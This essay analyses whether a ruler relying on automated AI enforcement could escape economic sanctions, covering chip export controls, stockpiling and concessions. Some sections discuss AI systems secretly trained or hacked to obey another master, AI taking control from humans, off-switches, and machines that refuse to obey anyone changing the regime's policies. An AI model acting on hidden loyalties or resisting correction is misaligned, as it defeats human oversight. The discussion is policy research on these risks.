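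Russia's treatment of its technology workers suggests that a ruler may have to keep many more of them content than the machines require. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let those who stayed postpone military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their employers from taxes. Seven months later, it excused IT workers from mobilisation. Gunitsky argues that a government can't tell in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to hold on to everyone it might need. Russia also needed programmers for its banks and factories, which would explain some of this generosity even if the government didn't fear betrayal.

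The earlier calculation assumed that a ruler with only five engineers could watch them all closely. If Gunitsky is right, the ruler would also have to satisfy thousands of other people with the same skills, many of whom could find work abroad. A foreign government could then pressure the ruler by offering those people visas.

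## Would a ruler with automated enforcement be immune?

A visa offer threatens a ruler only if somebody the ruler needs accepts it. A ruler who needed nobody would seem to be safe from visa offers, frozen bank accounts and hungry soldiers alike. The argument that full automation would make a ruler immune to sanctions has four premises:

1. Sanctions remove rulers only when people the rulers need stop serving them.
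2. Machines can replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders.
3. Machines can replace the workers and taxpayers who provide a ruler's income.
4. Once machines have replaced both groups, sanctions have no other route to the ruler.

Even if all four are true, they show only that sanctions can't remove the ruler. The ruler might still change a policy to get sanctions lifted, or have fewer weapons because of them.

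### Where the argument comes from

Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, made most of this argument in 2016 in a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons and expected them to spread until even states that couldn't build them could buy them, openly or on the black market. Authoritarian leaders, Roff argued, would want them mainly for use at home. Human enforcers expect pay and status, and a leader has to worry about their discontent. Autonomous weapons would remove both problems, and the leader could also use them to frighten members of the winning coalition instead of paying them.

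Roff considered the objection that every leader needs a bureaucracy whose members will want something in return. She replied that every past system of oppression had relied on human enforcers, so a dictator with machines might not need to satisfy people as past dictators did. That makes immunity conceivable, but it doesn't show that machines could do the work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar extend the argument from the police to the whole state in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that replacing workers with AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a leader who seized power with human help could later replace those helpers too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI supporters might stay loyal permanently, because a regime could copy its values unchanged from one system to the next.

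These writers were concerned with coups, uprisings and the concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* doesn't discuss economic sanctions, and neither does MacAskill and Moorhouse's passage on automated armies. Roff's post doesn't mention sanctions either, but it says a leader's chances of surviving by automated violence would depend partly on free resources and foreign aid, both of which sanctions can reduce. The claim that such a ruler would be immune to sanctions therefore goes beyond what these writers say, and Roff's conditions count against it.

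### Technicians, commanders and guards

Lian's point that people still have to carry out orders is a strong objection today, but it will weaken as machines improve. A more lasting objection is that the last people to be replaced would be the most powerful ones, such as the commander who chooses the targets and the engineer who installs the updates. A foreign government could then look for someone to pressure among a few hundred people instead of 100,000 soldiers.

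A commenter on Roff's post saw the small number as an advantage for the ruler. If riot-control robots needed remote operators, the operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, with digital records of everything they did. A few armed loyalists could watch many operators. The ruler would still have to keep those loyalists happy, but that would be cheap. Iraq's illicit oil income under the embargo would have been enough to pay 1,000 supporters $850,000 a year each.

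A foreign government is unlikely to outbid that with money, but it could offer things that the ruler can't, such as a safe home abroad for an engineer's family. If even one engineer accepted, that might be enough to do serious damage. But the ruler would know this and could refuse to let the family travel.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to eventually replace the engineers too, since AI systems could develop and test their own successors. The ruler would then have to trust whichever system maintained the others.

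### Machines with another master

A ruler doesn't have to pay AI systems to keep them loyal, but someone may have trained them to obey a different person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the head of an AI company is the most likely to do this, though a foreign adversary could too. An outsider might instead hack the machines. If one developer's AI had designed most of them, a few shared flaws could be enough to compromise the majority. The plotters might not need a majority, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack would be especially attractive to a foreign enemy, because it could give the enemy control of an army instead of only disabling it.

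Sanctions would do little to cause any of this, because a fall in the ruler's oil revenue doesn't make a robot disloyal. But sanctions could give a person with access to the machines a reason to seize them. In the model calculation, this lowered the automated ruler's chance of survival by more than it lowered that of a ruler with human enforcers. Sanctions could also leave the ruler with fewer suppliers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single provider can subvert all of it. A ruler under an embargo may have to take whatever one friendly government offers, or buy from smugglers without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the goods.

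The machines could also pursue aims that nobody intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that leading experts consider the risk of AI systems taking control from humans substantial. A ruler could still be removed this way, but sanctions would have played no part and the population might be no better off.

A cautious ruler could reduce these dangers by using simple, well-tested machines and keeping them off public networks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement, so that humans could stop an automated coup. A dictator could install one for the same purpose, but anyone who got hold of it could disarm the dictator.

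### Robots paid for in foreign currency

The third premise is that machines could replace the workers and taxpayers who provide the ruler's income. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an early 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A robot that ran for 8,000 hours a year, about as many as four soldiers work, would cost $144,000 at $18 an hour and $8,000 at $1. Four of Assad's conscripts, at $40 a month each, together earned $1,920 a year.

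Even at $1 an hour, then, the robot would cost about four times as much as the conscripts' pay. A poor ruler who bought robots for their loyalty would need more income than before.

The ruler would also have to pay for much of the equipment in foreign currency. Assad could pay his conscripts in Syrian pounds, which his own central bank issued, though inflation soon reduced their value. He couldn't have bought imported motors and batteries with them. A ruler who replaces local soldiers with imported machines therefore depends less on the soldiers and more on foreign customers, whose purchases earn the currency to pay for the machines.

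The ruler's economy may need some willing workers too. In *Democracy and Robots*, a 2018 set of slides, Gartzke argues that ordinary people lose political influence as they become less valuable as workers and soldiers, and that robotic police make them easier to control. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which a government can't extract by force and has to reward. That exception would disappear if AI could also do the knowledge work.

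A country that could make everything it needed would depend much less on foreign trade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the country that leads in AI could end up with a larger economy than all the others combined. In one version of the argument, that country would first need to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Most personalist rulers govern far smaller economies, so the countries imposing sanctions would be more likely to pull ahead than their targets.

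A reader objected in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a long enough head start, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The reader added that even an embargo might fail, depending on how many factories and raw materials the country needed to start building a robot economy. On this view, a small dictatorship could become immune to sanctions, but sanctions would be one of the main things that could stop it from reaching that point.

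### Chips, spare parts and time

Machines can also stop working without anyone changing sides. Unlike a policeman, who can still come to work unpaid, a drone can't fly without a battery. So the first premise may not hold for an automated regime even if it holds for human-run ones.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such supplies, for example. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers advanced AI chips for data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,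 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that traders there will divert them. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), wrote that it wanted to stop customers from getting round limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. An earlier rule, from January, required licence applicants to list any remote users from eight places, including Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. These rules are meant to limit what rival countries can do with AI, not to bring down their rulers.

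A ruler could prepare for such an embargo by stockpiling. Suppose a fifth of a force of 10,000 machines wears out each year. With 6,000 spares in storage, the force would stay at full strength for three years, then shrink to 8,000, 6,400 and about 5,100 machines over the next three. The embargo would therefore take six years to cut the force roughly in half, and Langer's estimates imply that the effect of sanctions on coups has faded to nothing by then. Pressure on people seems to work early if it works at all, but pressure on machines would build up slowly, so senders would have to keep their coalition together for years before they saw much effect.

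Making chips at home would be a more lasting answer to sanctions. Gomes, in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, presents a model in which a harsh autocracy can coexist with rapid progress in AI, as long as its digital surveillance works well. The model doesn't show that any particular dictatorship could make its own chips, since doing so requires machinery and materials from several countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no one country controls them. That would also make it harder for a dictator to acquire a complete supply chain. But a police force may not need the newest chips. Older ones can run software that recognises faces and steers drones, and a ruler could run a good deal of it on fewer chips than the American threshold.

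The reply with the most evidence behind it is that the ruler could buy from friendly suppliers. Russia's arms makers kept getting critical foreign components after 2022. The Insider reports that sanctions force Russia and North Korea to import AI chips through semi-legal schemes and pay extra for them. A ruler may be able to afford this. If a ruler spent $50 million a year on chips and smugglers doubled the price, the embargo would cost an extra $50 million a year, which is less than Iraq earned from illicit oil in an average month.

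Some targets can also retaliate. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic goods require, in exchange. Few dictators control anything other countries need so badly.

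These replies suggest that a supply embargo would weaken an automated force slowly and incompletely. It could still be decisive if the ruler had barely enough machines to stay in power.

### Foreign armies and old age

Even if sanctions don't threaten a ruler at home, they could make it easier for another country to invade. Foreign armies removed both Amin and Maduro, and automation may make such interventions easier. Gartzke argues that military robots would let technologically advanced countries topple governments and occupy territory with few casualties of their own. The ruler's machines would have to fight the invader's, and an embargo on parts could put them at a disadvantage.

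Robots wouldn't make such wars risk-free for the invader. Gartzke points out that a weaker country that can't kill enemy soldiers on the battlefield has a strong reason to attack the enemy's civilians instead. That threat could protect the ruler for as long as foreign governments believed it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death alongside foreign intervention as past sources of instability. A ruler with fully automated enforcement would still grow old, and a successor would need control of the machines. Sanctioning states that had failed to remove the ruler could offer relief to a successor who agreed to govern differently. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a regime could copy its values from one AI system to the next, the machines might continue the old policies and refuse to obey anyone who tried to change them.

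### What a secure ruler might still concede

Marinov's work suggests that automation would also spare a ruler from having to make concessions, since a leader whose office is safe has little reason to give way. But safety makes some concessions less dangerous. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) argued that the effects of economic liberalisation depend on how strong the regime's elites are compared with the leader. When they are strong, the dictator has to accommodate them, often by repressing outsiders to protect insiders. A ruler who no longer needed the elites could give up their privileges as a concession.

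A simple calculation combines these two effects. Let *V* be the value of staying in office and *R* the value to the ruler of getting sanctions lifted. Let *h* be the extra risk of losing office if sanctions continue, and *g* the extra risk from conceding, for example because a concession angers the generals. Let *D* be how much the ruler personally dislikes the concession. The ruler concedes if

*R* + *hV* > *D* + *gV*.

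If *V* is 100, *R* is 5 and *h* is 4 percent, the left side is 9. Suppose the sender wants the ruler to open a state oil company to foreign firms. The ruler doesn't much mind (*D* is 1), but the generals live off the company, so conceding adds 10 percent to the risk of losing office (*g*). The right side is 11 and the ruler refuses. Now suppose the sender wants the ruler to end a war. The ruler cares a great deal about it (*D* is 7), but the generals are tired of it and *g* is only 1 percent. The right side is 8 and the ruler agrees.

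Full automation would bring *h* and *g* close to zero, leaving only *R* and *D*. The ruler would then open the oil company, because 5 is more than 1, but would continue the war, because 5 is less than 7. In this example, automation makes the ruler more willing to trade away other people's interests and less willing to give up a personal ambition.

The Fortune interview gives two recent examples of economic change under American pressure. The United States has pushed Venezuela to liberalise since capturing Maduro, and Cuba has started reforms. Neither government has automated its enforcement, and Venezuela changed course only after a raid removed its president, so neither case shows what a secure ruler would concede.

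The ruler might also want things that no machine at home can provide, such as access to money in foreign banks, medical treatment abroad or recognition as a head of state. Foreign governments, banks and courts could withhold these, as they withheld Venezuelan assets from Maduro. The sender's leverage depends on how much the ruler wants or needs them. Someone who never travels and has moved all their money home would lose little.

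Sanctions that only constrain a ruler can work without the ruler's agreement. If an embargo keeps 2,000 police robots out of the country, the ruler has 2,000 fewer robots, however secure the regime is. Full automation therefore offers the most protection against removal, only partial protection against demands for concessions, and perhaps none against constraint until the country can supply itself.

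### Partly, mostly and fully automated regimes

Most rulers who automated their enforcement would do it gradually. The table shows how strong each of the four routes might be at three stages.

| Route | Partly automated: AI finds opponents and people arrest them | Mostly automated: machines patrol under the control of a few hundred people | Fully automated: machines enforce, maintain and produce |
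|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Strong, because many officers and officials could defect | Fewer people matter, but each could do more damage | Closed, unless someone can seize the machines |
| Public | Weaker than before, though police may still refuse to shoot | Weak, though strikes still cost the ruler money | Nearly closed, because strikes cost the ruler little |
| Revenue | Strong if supporters' pay depends on money from abroad | Strong if the ruler has to import machines | Depends on whether the ruler still needs to trade |
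| Supply | Limited, because rifles last for decades | Strongest, because machines need foreign parts and updates | Strong until the country makes its own parts |

Existing regimes are only partly automated, so the other two columns are predictions. In these regimes, surveillance already affects the public route by discouraging protests before they start. The police needn't arrest an organiser to deter people who know that cameras can identify them. Global Voices reports that AI cameras in African countries cluster where opposition parties organise, not where crime is highest.

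Public pressure can still work, though. In 2022, protesters in China helped to end most Covid restrictions despite some of the heaviest surveillance in the world. But Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters, which gave people a reason to stay at home next time.

A mostly automated regime could be more exposed to sanctions than either a human-run regime or a fully automated one. Its ruler has dismissed most of the soldiers but can't yet produce the machines that replaced them. If the drones stop flying, recruiting and training a new police force may take months, and the recruits will know how the ruler treated the last one. A sensible ruler would keep some human units in reserve, but would have to keep paying them.

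### A population the ruler does not need

A comprehensive embargo makes ordinary people poorer, usually including some enforcers or their relatives. In Syria, soldiers went hungry too. If enforcement were automated, the population could starve without weakening the force that kept the ruler in power.

A government with a budget of 100 might spend 20 on its machines and the ruler's household and 80 on the population. If an embargo halved the budget, the ruler could keep spending the 20 and cut the population's share to 30, a fall of more than 60 percent. Sanctions would have to cut the budget by more than 80 percent before the ruler had to spend less on the machines or the household.

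A human-run government also protects its supporters first, but it has stronger reasons to look after everyone else. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that elites extended political rights partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around the time of major wars. If rulers need neither soldiers nor workers, those reasons disappear.

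A ruler might still feed people out of pride or religious duty, or to have human helpers available if the machines failed. Governments of oil states don't always neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. A rich automated economy could also easily afford the food, since feeding 20 million people at a dollar a day each would cost about $7.3 billion a year. The danger of neglect is greatest in a poor country under an embargo, where food and spare parts would compete for the same money.

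Such a ruler could also use hunger as a bargaining tool. Public suffering in Iraq did much to discredit comprehensive sanctions, but Hussein still had to worry about unrest. A ruler with nothing to fear from the population could turn away food aid and let conditions get worse until the sanctioning states gave in.

Comprehensive sanctions could therefore do more harm for less leverage. They might still reduce the foreign currency available to buy machines, but an embargo on the machines' parts would limit the supply more directly. Even that narrower embargo could disrupt hospitals and water pumps, which use many of the same chips, motors and batteries as police robots. It would need exemptions for these uses, and smugglers would try to exploit them.

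### Acting before automation is complete

If a finished automated regime would be hard to remove, foreign governments have a reason to act while the ruler still needs people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly argue that safeguards against coups have to be in place before AI can meaningfully help anyone seize power. Roff had the further concern that if even a few rulers survived through automated violence, others would copy them.

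An embargo would also do more damage while the ruler was building the force than after it was finished. In the earlier example, a fifth of the 10,000 machines wear out each year, so smugglers who brought in 2,000 a year could keep a finished force at full strength indefinitely. If the embargo started before the ruler had any machines, the same smugglers would supply only 3,600 working machines after two years and about 6,700 after five. During those years the ruler would still need human enforcers, so sanctions on the inner circle would still have some effect.

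Exporting countries could attach conditions to what they sell. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want contracts between AI companies and governments to restrict how officials can use the technology. They also suggest, more tentatively, a firm rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Their proposals are for democracies, but a company could build the same restrictions into equipment for export. A dictator would probably look for another seller, so this would work only if the main producers agreed to it.

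Early pressure could also backfire, because sanctions that make human supporters less reliable make machines more attractive to the ruler. In the earlier model calculation, automation raised the ruler's chance of survival by 38 percentage points without sanctions and by 53 points under severe ones. Sanctions on generals alone could therefore speed up automation, which would make those sanctions useless. To avoid this, a sender would have to restrict the supply of machines at the same time.

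Senders would also have to decide which governments are trying to automate their enforcement. Many countries buy face-recognition cameras, but most may never build an armed robot force. Sanctioning them all would hurt many people to prevent a danger that might never arise. Orders of armed machines for domestic use would be a better warning sign, especially if the ruler was also dismissing human units.

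Another sign would be a command system that lets one person direct the whole force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments divide control of military AI among several officials, so that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Those imposing sanctions could make such a division a condition for lifting them. A ruler who wanted the machines to avoid depending on other people would give up much of that benefit by agreeing. The demand would therefore have the best chance while the generals could still make it dangerous for the ruler to refuse.
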